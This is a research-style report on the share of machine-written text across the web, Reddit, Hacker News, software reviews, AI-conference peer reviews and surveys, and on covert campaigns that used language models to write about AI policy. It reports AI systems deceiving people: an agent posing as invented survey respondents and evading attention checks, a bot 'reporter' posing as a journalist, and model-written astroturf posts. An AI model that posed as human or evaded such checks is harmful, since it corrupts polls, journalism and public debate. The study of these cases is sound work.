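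| He and Govindan | New English sites, 15 pages each | January to July 2026 | Binoculars | 21%, lower bound |

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written depend on whether they count sites or articles, because some owners publish on an enormous scale. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and held more than 290,000 posts between them. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author. These sites add only 18 to a count of sites, but they can outweigh thousands of ordinary blogs in a count of articles.

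At least for articles, the estimate doesn't depend much on whether AI-edited text is counted. In Graphite's sample, GPTZero labelled 6.4% of articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. The true share of AI-edited articles is probably higher, because AI editing is hard to detect.

Detector error is the remaining difference, and a short formula can correct for it. Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. The detector flags a share *s* of the machine-written pages and a share *f* of the others, so the total flagged share is *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

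*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. With the average error rates that Graphite measured, it makes little difference, changing a flagged share of 49.9% to a prevalence of 49.6%.

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, so *f* is about 1%. Correcting Pew's 10% would give 24% only if (0.10 − 0.01)/(*s* − 0.01) = 0.24, which requires a sensitivity *s* of about 39%. With the 72% sensitivity that Visokay and colleagues measured on English texts, the corrected figure is only about 13%.

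Pew's sample is only in English, so its figure is better compared with the 32.8% for English-only pages than with the 24% for all languages. This makes the gap wider, and a sensitivity of about 28% would be needed to close it.

Detector error therefore explains little of the difference. The model's own estimates support this, because they imply that Open Pangram caught at least 90% of machine-written English pages after 2021, more than in the benchmark tests. Correcting Pew's figure at that rate would leave it at about 10%.

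Most of the gap comes from which pages the two teams counted and what text they gave the detector. Pew's sample includes pages with too little text for Visokay and colleagues to count. If 58% of English pages had enough text, as in Common Crawl as a whole, and none of the shorter pages were machine-written, 32.8% of the longer pages would be 19% of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages if they did not extract the main text first, which is still above 10%. The detector cut-offs may explain part of the remaining gap, since the one Visokay and colleagues used flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, while Pew's flagged about 1% of its early pages.

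So both results can be roughly right. Machine-written text appears on perhaps one in ten English pages overall, and on about one in three of those with a substantial amount of text. The two studies also agree on where it is most common. Pew found about twice as much on .com sites as on .org sites, and about ten times as much as on .edu or .gov sites.

The findings on the trend are harder to reconcile. Graphite found no growth in the machine-written share of new articles after early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the machine-written share of the whole web nearly doubled. If the share among new pages stays constant, the overall share can still rise, but ever more slowly. Suppose that new pages replace 20% of the web each year and half of them are machine-written. If 10% of the web is machine-written at the start, the overall share rises by about 20% × (50 − 10) = 8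 points in a year. If 25% is machine-written at the start, it rises by only 5 points.

The growth of machine-written text may have sped up outside English articles. On pages that combine English with another language, growth rose from 2.7 points a year before January 2025 to 9.2 points a year afterwards. But Open Pangram made the most false alarms on these pages before 2022, and the pilot with gradually drifting error rates showed a late decline in prevalence. All five studies show the large rise since 2022, but only one clearly shows the recent acceleration, and that result depends on how detector error has changed.

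### More positive and more alike

Dolezal and colleagues also used a program to rate the tone of the pages. Machine-written and AI-assisted pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for human-written pages. The share of positive pages was higher in months with more machine-written text, with a correlation of 0.56.

The kind of site could explain some of this, since business pages tend to be positive whoever writes them. He and Govindan found that 80% of mostly machine-written sites in Common Crawl had a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, compared with 60% of other sites. Dolezal and colleagues did not compare machine-written and human pages of the same kind, so their result does not show that using a model makes a given page more positive.

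Machine-written pages also varied less in meaning. On a measure that compares what texts are about, two machine-written pages were on average 33% more similar than two human-written ones. The average scores were 0.070 and 0.053, where 1 is the closest possible match, so two random pages of either kind still had little in common. Writing style did not become measurably more uniform.

Most of the American adults the researchers surveyed believed that false information was becoming more common as AI text spread. The researchers found no such rise, but their test could easily have missed one. A language model picked out up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people each looked for evidence on the claims from five pages. That is at most 250 pages over 33 months, or about eight a month. The test also compared whole months, so it provides little evidence about whether a machine-written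 page is more likely to contain errors than a human-written one.

### Pages about AI

None of the five studies reports how many pages about AI are machine-written, let alone how many pages that judge an AI system's reliability are. There are reasons to expect a high share, since such pages are often recent, in English and on .com domains, and He and Govindan found that companies selling online software are among the businesses that use language models to fill their sites. But people who write about AI for a living may be more careful about using it, or better at hiding that they used it.

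Visokay and colleagues plan to release the text of their sampled pages with the detector scores. A researcher could then select the pages that review AI products and apply the same correction to estimate, with fairly little work, what share is machine-written. That estimate would still leave out much of the testimony people rely on. Common Crawl misses many of the large social media platforms, the 500-character minimum excludes most single comments and short reviews, and a long thread of replies counts as one page, no matter who wrote each reply.

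## How much machine-written text is there in reviews, forums, peer review and surveys?

The share of machine-written text varies widely by source. Detectors have flagged a few percent of Reddit posts, about a quarter of business-software reviews in 2023 (a figure inflated by false alarms), and about a fifth of the reviews at a large AI conference. The conference reviews assess AI research papers, and none of these counts includes a separate figure for reviews of AI products.

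### Reddit

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined posts and comments from 51 large Reddit forums (subreddits) between January 2022 and December 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT and counted a text as machine-written only if its estimated probability of being so was at least 99%. They excluded texts shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which removed about three quarters of the 38 million comments. None of the subreddits is devoted to AI products, although r/technology and r/learnprogramming probably include some discussion of them.

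Flagged comments were rare overall but reached several percent in some subreddits in some months. The share peaked at 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% in r/askscience, both in July 2023, while r/politics never went above 1.3%. The highest figure, 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023, is doubtful because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues found that these earlier comments were repetitive and often lacked punctuation, and they suspect older text generators wrote them. But repetitive text is easy to predict whoever writes it, so the detector may also have flagged some human spam.

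Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimated share. The researchers chose the stricter setting to avoid false alarms, so the true share may well be higher than their figures. An earlier study they cite used a different kind of detector on 982,000 Reddit posts from 2022 to mid-2024 and put the share at about 2.5%. It found about 40% on Medium, a blogging platform, and Quora, a question-and-answer site, so a figure for Reddit is a poor guide to other platforms.

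La Cava and colleagues also conclude that a small group of users produces most of the machine-written text. At the peak, about 2% of users had posted flagged comments, and in later months the detector flagged roughly a fifth of what such users wrote. The possibility of false alarms weakens this evidence for a group of heavy users. The researchers excluded people with a single post, but someone with five long comments, one of them wrongly flagged, would look the same as someone who uses a model for a fifth of their comments.

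There is little sign that voting keeps machine-written comments out of sight on Reddit. La Cava and colleagues compared the votes for flagged and human comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. In 76 of them there was no consistent difference, and in 25 of the other 26 the flagged comments scored higher. Seven of those 26 come from r/teenagers, where the flags are least trustworthy. Flagged comments were also longer, which may have earned them votes. For posts that start a thread, the differences more often went against machine-written text.

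The flagged comments also expressed more admiration than human comments and, in most kinds of subreddit, drew fewer parallels with the writer's own life. Someone choosing an AI tool would want to read about such personal experience.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested whether forums where people ask for practical help are especially likely to fill up with machine-written answers. They compared informational subreddits, such as r/techsupport and r/legaladvice, with hobby subreddits, such as r/knitting. They used each subreddit's average detector score in 2021–22 and in 2024–25, rather than labelling individual texts as human or machine-written, and subtracted the change in the hobby group from the change in the informational group. This cancels out any constant bias in the detector.

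To convert detector scores into shares of machine-written posts, the researchers had four language models write posts to match real titles and measured how much higher these scored than human posts. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 units higher. The average score for informational subreddits rose by 0.053 units relative to hobby subreddits, so their machine-written share of posts rose by about 0.053/2.48, or 2.1 percentage points, more. Using the hardest model to detect, the figure was 3.4 points. Comments showed no extra rise. Binoculars, the better detector for comments, gave a change of −0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −3.0 to 2.2.

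This result doesn't contradict the peaks La Cava and colleagues found, because it measures the difference between two groups, not the level in either. If machine-written comments had risen from zero to 10% in both groups, the method would show no change. The average score of posts fell in both groups, which would be surprising if most posts had become machine-written, but other changes in how people write could have hidden a rise in machine-written posts.

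The result for comments also depends on whether the detectors can recognise text from the models used. On replies by GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and Binoculars had only 0.70. Ibrahim and Zaki can therefore say little about answers written with newer models. Their sample, too, has no subreddit about AI products.

Counting bots would not show how much forum text is machine-written. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots, sorted them into 18 types, and found that the number of active bots has been falling since early 2022. Most of these bots are open about being bots and do useful work such as moderation. Covert bots often disappear before they collect the ten votes that the study required. A bot count would also miss machine-written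 answers that people paste into threads from chatbots.

### Hacker News

In *How much of Hacker News is AI?*, the developer beekthos (2026) found the word "AI" in 14.4% of the titles submitted in 2026 to Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links, up from 10.9% in 2025. These figures measure how often AI is the topic, and people may have written every one of those pages.

The blogger lcamtuf, in *How much of HN is AI?*, checked the topic and authorship of the top five Hacker News stories for each day of February 2026. On all but three days, at least one was about language models. lcamtuf then ran the stories through the AI-text detector Pangram and read the ones it flagged, and the flags seemed correct. One flagged story, the third on 19 February, was titled "AI is not a coworker, it's an exoskeleton". If Pangram and lcamtuf are right, a machine-written opinion about what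 AI is good for was among the day's most prominent items on a site that many programmers read.

The evidence on comments is more indirect. *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (marginalia.nu, 2026) compared about 700 Hacker News comments from new accounts with about 700 recent comments from the whole site. Em dashes, arrows and similar symbols, which language models use often, appeared in 17.5% of the comments from new accounts and 1.8% of the others. Comments from new accounts also mentioned AI more often (18.7% compared with 11.8%).

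If machine writing explains the whole difference in symbols, models wrote at least about 16% of the new accounts' comments. But the comparison does not show whether the comments with em dashes are the ones about AI, and people may join the site to discuss AI. The comparison is still a good reason to run a proper detector on new accounts' comments about AI tools, if they are long enough.

### Software reviews

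The best-known figure for software reviews comes from Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector and so has an interest in the result. *Study Finds More Than 26% of G2 Reviews Are AI-Generated* reports that the company ran its detector on 187,000 reviews from G2, a site for reviews of business software. The detector flagged just over 26% of the reviews posted after ChatGPT's release, an increase of 92.8% on earlier years. All the reviews had at least 100 words, which makes them easier to judge than most product reviews.

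An increase of 92.8% to 26% means the detector flagged about 13.5% of reviews before ChatGPT existed. In the first 11 months of 2022 it flagged 15.2%. Originality.ai accepts that the 5% or so flagged before 2020 were false alarms, and attributes the growth after that to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some reviewers may have used early writing tools built on GPT-3, but it is unlikely that one review in ten came from such tools before most people had heard of them. Many of the flags in 2022 were therefore probably false alarms too.

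The correction formula from the previous section shows how much this matters. The table assumes that the detector catches 95% of machine-written reviews and compares two false-positive rates: the 5% that Originality.ai accepts and the 15.2% that would apply if every flag in 2022 was wrong.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Dec 2022 to Sept 2023 (25.6% flagged) | Latest months (about 19% flagged) |
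|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% machine-written | 16% machine-written |
| 15.2% | 13% machine-written | 5% machine-written |

So the headline figure of 26% is too high under either assumption, though machine-written reviews almost certainly became more common after ChatGPT's release. The share peaked at 34.6% in June 2023, and the fall to 19% began in August. Originality.ai suggests that fewer people were submitting such reviews or that G2 had begun to filter them.

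The detector flagged 26.9% of reviews with four stars or more and 16.0% of those with one star or less. With a false-positive rate of 5%, machine-written text would be twice as common in the favourable reviews as in the unfavourable ones, and with a rate of 15.2% it would be about 15 times as common. The difference could also arise if the detector is more likely to mistake human praise than human criticism for machine writing. Originality.ai could check this by comparing the ratings of the pre-2020 reviews it flagged, but it does not report that comparison.

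As with the nurse's review, a flag doesn't show that the reviewer never used the software. Reviews under a visible name were flagged more often (27.5%) than anonymous ones (21.8%), so anonymity doesn't explain the pattern.

G2 covers some AI products, but the analysis does not separate them from accounting packages and other ordinary software. It also ends in autumn 2023, before most of today's AI agents existed. A new count limited to AI products would be much more useful here.

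### Peer review at AI conferences

At AI conferences, researchers review one another's papers, and organisers rely on the scores to decide which to accept. Those reviews are expert testimony about AI research, including research on how reliable AI systems are.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that language models wrote or substantially changed between 6% and 17% of the review text at four leading machine-learning conferences held in 2023 and 2024. La Cava and colleagues cite this range less precisely, as the share of reviews that models produced.

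Liang, Izzo and colleagues estimated the share of machine-written text across all the reviews at a conference, without judging individual reviews. They measured how often particular words appear in human and machine-written text, then found the mixture of the two that best fitted the words in the reviews. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of machine-written ones and 2% of a conference's sentences, about 10% of the conference's sentences are machine-written. The estimated share was higher among reviews submitted close to the deadline and among those whose reviewers reported low confidence.

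The share appears to have grown. In November 2025, Pangram ran its detector on about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. Pangram, like Originality.ai, sells the detector it used, but independent tests have found that Pangram's makes few false alarms on long English texts, which conference reviews usually are. ICLR papers typically get about four reviews each, so if the machine-written ones were spread at random, about 61% of papers would have received at least one.

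AI-assisted peer reviews may also be slightly more generous. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used GPTZero to estimate that at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. When an AI-assisted review and an unassisted one gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted review gave the higher score 53.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Among papers near the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one.

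Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the explanation that reviewers use AI on better papers, but it doesn't rule out differences between the reviewers. A reviewer who is short of time or unsure of the subject may be both more lenient and more likely to use AI, and would then have given a generous score without it. Either way, a conference that treats these reviews as independent expert opinions overestimates how much expertise it is getting.

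### Surveys

Most people learn what the public thinks of AI from surveys, which a language model can now answer convincingly. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), by the political scientist Sean Westwood, describes an agent he built to fill in online questionnaires as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. It kept track of its earlier answers, wrote in a style that suited its supposed education, and could shift the result of a poll when Westwood instructed it to.

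This shows what an agent can do, but it does not measure how many survey responses come from agents. There is some evidence that real respondents use models. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of respondents on a platform that supplies paid research participants said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The figure does not measure how many had a model choose their answers to multiple-choice questions, or how many respondents were not real people.

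For a poll on trust in AI, the effect of such answers depends on how common they are and on how far they differ from human ones. Let *c* be the share of responses that come from machines, *h* the share of people who trust AI, and *m* the share of machine responses that express trust. The poll will report

(1 − *c*)*h* + *cm*

which differs from the truth by *c*(*m* − *h*). If 40% of people trust AI, 90% of the machine responses express trust, and 5% of responses come from machines, the poll will report 42.5%. An error of 2.5 points is within the usual margin for a poll of 1,000 people, about three points either way. But that margin covers only chance, and a larger sample shrinks it without shrinking the error from machine responses.

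Trends are easier to distort. If the machine share went from zero to 10% between two polls, reported trust would rise by five points even if nobody changed their mind. A 10% machine share would not distort the headline figure if the machine answers matched the human average, but pollsters would have no way of knowing whether they did.

How people join a survey greatly affects how easily fake respondents can get in. Many online panels let anyone sign up and pay them for each questionnaire, so one operator could pose as many people. Pew recruits the panel for its surveys on AI by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, which makes it very hard to enrol people who don't exist. A real member could still ask a chatbot for the answers. Polls on AI that let anyone sign up therefore deserve more suspicion than polls like Pew's, although nobody has shown that machine responses have changed the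 results of either kind.

### Public consultations

Governments also ask the public about proposed rules, and at least one such consultation has received many automated responses. In October 2023 the UK government asked for views on smoking and youth vaping. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the health department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as bot responses. Almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while four in five of the valid responses supported them. If all 27,921 valid respondents answered that question, counting the bот responses would have cut support to about one in five.

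According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and nearly all of them answered just three questions. A simple script can produce such responses, so the case does not show that anyone used a language model. The researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, could not independently check the department's classification or find out who sent the responses. The department left the flagged responses out of its decision, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

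An organised campaign can also get real people to send its words. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reported that 26% of the individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping reforms contained text from an industry campaign's template. The repeated wording exposed the campaign. A language model could reword the template for every sender, and officials who searched for repeated text would find nothing. The same would be true of a consultation on AI rules, where AI companies have as much at stake as the vaping industry had in the vaping reforms.

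## Who uses machines to write about AI, and what do they say?

Both supporters and opponents of the American AI industry have used language models to write about it while hiding who they were. In the best-documented cases, an anonymous news site published machine-written articles attacking the industry's critics, and people in China used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centers. Nearly all of this text concerns AI policy, such as regulation and electricity prices. There is evidence that a few campaigns used fake accounts to make claims about how well or how safely AI products work, but not that they used machines to write those claims.

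### A news site without reporters

In April 2026, Michael Chen, a reporter for The Wire by Acutus, emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against OpenAI. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concludes that Chen was almost certainly a program and that Acutus had no human reporters.

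Acutus went online on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, with no bylines or named editors. Johnston ran them all through the detector Pangram, which classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written. Pangram's usual error rate would produce less than one false alarm in 94 articles, though its classifications of articles as partly AI-generated are less certain.

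The site's own code also suggests, independently of any detector, that AI wrote the articles. Acutus sent the code of its editing dashboard to every visitor's browser. The dashboard had a field for background that "the AI" would use in writing the story, a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", and a place for interviews submitted by an "agent". Another public address on the site returned a log of how each article was produced. A program checked the draft and listed problems, and a user then presumably accepted or rejected its corrections. The median time from the first correction to the last was 44 seconds, and publication followed a median of 10 seconds later, so if a person was in charge, they had no time to read the articles carefully. For 42 of the 94 articles, the program's overall verdict was still that the text needed revision.

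Some of the quotations came from real people. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with a group he took to be independent journalists. Many other quotations seem to come from older web pages. A reader who recognised Fuller's name would have had good reason to trust the article, even though no journalist had written it.

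About 15% of the articles, or roughly 14, dealt with AI. They criticised Anthropic, objected to AI laws in both Democratic and Republican states, and blamed journalists and activists for recent violence against OpenAI. One attacked John Sherman, a former broadcaster who warns about the dangers of AI and had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks. The article named the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and reported that Acutus had asked each one whether they would keep working with him. Sherman could have lost work because of those messages even if nobody read the article.

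The evidence about who paid for Acutus is weaker than the evidence that a machine wrote its articles. Johnston's argument links the site through two Republican firms to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts). Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. The site had also quoted him as an expert, and many of its articles suited Novus's clients. One of those clients is Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. The super PAC has $125 million, mostly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

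A client list does not show which client paid for which article, or whether any did. Johnston writes only that the super PAC, Leading the Future, "appears" to be funding the site, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls the connection to OpenAI "not a smoking gun". In a statement quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, the super PAC said that it had not known of the platform, that a vendor appeared to have used it, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. So a company working for Leading the Future probably used Acutus, though the statement does not specify for which articles or on whose orders.

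Few people seem to have read Acutus. Besides the four posts on X, a Google search found almost nothing about it. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), the site had published nothing new by August. But it had run for months before anyone noticed. Its files also explicitly allowed AI companies' crawlers to read it, so its operators may have meant it for chatbots as well as people.

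### Sockpuppets, influencers and sign-ups

In June 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI, the non-profit sister organisation of Leading the Future, to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Obsolete reports some of the second account's posts. One, from two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property, showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". In others, the account claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away, or boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centers' cooling systems.

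The sponsor is much clearer here than in the Acutus case, because Build American AI admitted within days that one of its outside vendors was behind several such accounts, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. An organisation has little reason to admit this if it isn't true.

It is much less clear that a machine wrote any of the posts. Obsolete describes them in some detail, but neither it nor Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* gives any sign that a language model produced them. One person could easily write this many insults by hand. On present evidence, the accounts are sockpuppets and their posts are not machine-written testimony. Johnston does say that the same political network had earlier used AI-generated posts from another anonymous account to make opposition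 to OpenAI's critics, including Johnston, look popular. Johnston also found pornographic bot accounts that boosted posts linked to groups backed by Leading the Future, but these bots shared the posts rather than writing them.

The two accounts also had a small audience. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group hostile to the large technology companies, says that almost everyone who spread the accounts' posts was affiliated with Leading the Future.

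OpenAI denies any part in this. It says it has given no funding or support to Leading the Future or Build American AI, and that Brockman donated in a personal capacity. On 1 June it published a statement saying that groups campaigning on AI should not use astroturfing. But Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of its "corporate funders" in a text message to a Transformer reporter, and OpenAI continued to deny it. No one can settle the matter from public records, because a non-profit of this type does not have to disclose its donors.

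A larger set of fake accounts sided with Nvidia in the argument over selling advanced AI chips to China. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published by the Midas Project in November 2026, identifies more than 400 of them on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times, mostly against export controls. They also defended Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attacked Anthropic for its views on safety and dismissed worries about AI in general. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had not managed to find out who was behind them.

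Six of these accounts made the same point in nearly the same words, and another posted one reply three times in eight minutes. This is good evidence of coordination but poor evidence that a language model wrote the posts, since a model could easily have worded each one differently. People copying from a shared script would produce the same repetition.

Other campaigns clearly used real people. Lorenz reported in WIRED, after receiving an offer, that marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. More than 80 influencers on X have probably taken money to link to articles that mostly favour the AI industry, according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*. Most did not disclose any payment, but one did in an advertisement that named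 Build American AI.

Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or about a dollar per supporter. The advertisements had 10 to 12 million views by early March 2026. Most of the supporters seem to be real, though submitting an email address is weak evidence of conviction. Paid advertisements and influencers reached far more people than a machine-written news site did.

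### Posts from China against data centers

OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to write, which gives it more direct evidence of machine authorship than any detector. Its June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it banned. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) Both groups probably operated from China, where OpenAI does not offer its models, and used software to hide their location.

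OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members wrote their instructions in Chinese and asked for short English comments that would appear to come from Americans of various backgrounds. They also asked for comic strips about rising prices in a power grid operator's auctions for generating capacity. The comments were to blame data centers and say that ordinary households would pay. Fake accounts on X then posted the text and images next to links to real news stories.

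These posts misled readers about who was writing them, though their claims weren't necessarily false. The users took the auction prices from a legitimate regional newspaper, and Americans disagree in good faith about how much data centers add to their bills. OpenAI thinks the users worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The users also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, one of which explained how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook and keep spare accounts in case the platform closed some.

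The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs and technology to dominate other countries. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The vocabulary of the prompts suggested a link to China's police, but OpenAI could not establish which organisation the users belonged to. Both groups also worked on other subjects, such as insulting Chinese dissidents. Similarly, Acutus wrote about drug prices and Senate races, and the pro-Nvidia accounts supported one side in Sudan's civil war. Most of these operations cover AI as one of several topics, and they may work for several clients.

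OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity, and most of the posts it identified drew little or no response.

OpenAI depends on new data centers and would benefit if opposition to them looked foreign, and outsiders cannot check the prompts. But its report says that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had and that they failed, which a company would not write if it only wanted to discredit its opponents. Genuine opposition is also easy to find. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban on data centers in the city, according to the Tech Oversight Project.

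X reported something similar two months later. Nitzberg (2026) writes in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* that X's safety team had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which 200 were posting in ways that could manipulate debate on American AI and energy policy. Christoph (2026) writes in *Trump Called It*, published on the conservative site RedState, that those 200 claimed data centers raise household electricity prices and strain the grid, and that some posted AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich.

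An AI-generated cartoon doesn't show that a model also wrote the text around it. X has an interest too, because its owner develops the Grok models and runs very large data centers. The first group OpenAI reported had also posted images about data centers and electricity prices on X. The two companies may therefore have found some of the same accounts, so their reports should not count as proof of two separate campaigns.

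### Claims about how well AI products work

OpenAI's report contains one case of false testimony about an AI product. Beginning in late 2025, a set of X accounts posted variations on the same story, claiming that someone had got hold of their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says this was entirely untrue. It links the accounts to "Tech and Tariffs" because they repeatedly shared that group's posts and because, on one occasion, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were new and had few or no followers.

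None of the accounts with the stolen-data story appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. Their posts described invented personal experiences of an AI product, but either people or another company's model may have written them. OpenAI would have no way of seeing another company's model being used. Earlier in the year, it had reported that Chinese operations of this kind favour Chinese models that they run on their own computers.

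OpenAI was also judging a complaint against itself. Although it is in the best position to know whether ChatGPT leaked data, it has the strongest motive to deny a leak. The signs of coordination depend less on OpenAI's word, because they come from public posts and X had suspended the accounts without prompting from OpenAI. The story did not spread beyond X, and OpenAI found no large genuine account that repeated it.

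The clearest case of apparent promotion involves DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models. Cyabra, a company that sells software for finding fake accounts, counted 3,388 fake profiles that promoted DeepSeek. Cyabra reports that 15% of the profiles discussing DeepSeek on X were fake, twice the usual share, and says the fake profiles' tactics suggest the Chinese government may have been involved.

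If 15% is twice the usual share, about half of those fake profiles might have turned up in any discussion on X. Cyabra also says that 44.7% of the fake profiles were created in 2024, which it says fits the timing of DeepSeek's launch, but a year is a long period to match to one launch. The fake profiles produced 2,158 posts and comments, fewer than one each, so many may only have liked or shared what others wrote. These figures describe the activity of fake profiles, not how much of the praise came from a language model or whether DeepSeek was involved.

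Altman's suspicion about the posts praising Codex rests on less than this. Set side by side, the cases divide fairly neatly:

| Campaign | Main subject | Evidence that a model wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus (its articles on AI) | Regulation and the industry's critics | Detector results and the site's code |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Electricity prices | OpenAI's records of ChatGPT use |
| Tech and Tariffs | Trade and American power | OpenAI's records of ChatGPT use |
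| X's 200 accounts | Electricity prices and the grid | AI-generated cartoons only |
| Build American AI's vendor | The industry's critics | Not shown |
| Pro-Nvidia accounts | Chip exports | Not shown |
| Stolen-data story | Security of ChatGPT | Not shown |
| DeepSeek profiles | Praise for DeepSeek | Not shown |

All the strong evidence of machine writing comes from campaigns about policy. Some of these campaigns are indirectly relevant to reliability because they targeted people who testify about it. Someone who has seen "John Doomer" threaten violence may take the next warning about an unsafe AI system less seriously, even if it comes from a careful researcher. The article about Sherman could have the same effect, and neither needed to make any claim about what AI systems can do.

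No case about products has been proven, but that may reflect who investigates more than what companies do. OpenAI looks for covert influence operations among its own users, and the Midas Project tracks political money. Neither would be likely to investigate a firm that had a model write 50 friendly reviews of its coding assistant, and review sites rarely publish the records that would prove it. Acutus was discovered only because its bot wrote to a critic of the industry and its developers had left the dashboard code public. A more careful operator promoting a product instead of a policy would have been much harder to catch.

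## What do language models say about AI when no one directs them?

Language models lean both ways about AI. In laboratory tests, they favour AI as a career, some favour their own developer's products, and they overestimate how often they will succeed at a task. But without web access they can describe AI as it was a year or more ago, and they typically put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. In model-written text that people posted, researchers have measured only a more positive tone and greater leniency, and they did not look specifically at reviews of AI products.

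These leanings matter because much machine-written text about AI is probably not part of a campaign. Someone who asks a chatbot for a blog post comparing two coding tools, without saying which is better, leaves that judgment to the model.

### AI as a career choice

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. None could search the web, and the researchers turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum where they could.

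Trabelsi and colleagues first asked language models for five ranked recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of company to start. None of the 20 questions, each asked in five wordings, mentioned AI. It appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nearly every list of subjects to study or companies to start included it, compared with 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. Their questions also asked for the best or most promising options at present, and they cite other research in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

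The second experiment compared salary estimates with US government records. Employers who apply to hire certain foreign workers must report the prevailing wage, which is the standard pay for the occupation, area and skill level. The researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 others by occupation, industry, state, year and wage level. The models overestimated the wage by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In 495 of the matched pairs, the researchers swapped the two job titles and kept all other details the same. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, but the recorded wages of the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher. The title thus raised estimates about 7% more than the recorded wages justify (1.102/1.027 ≈ 1.07).

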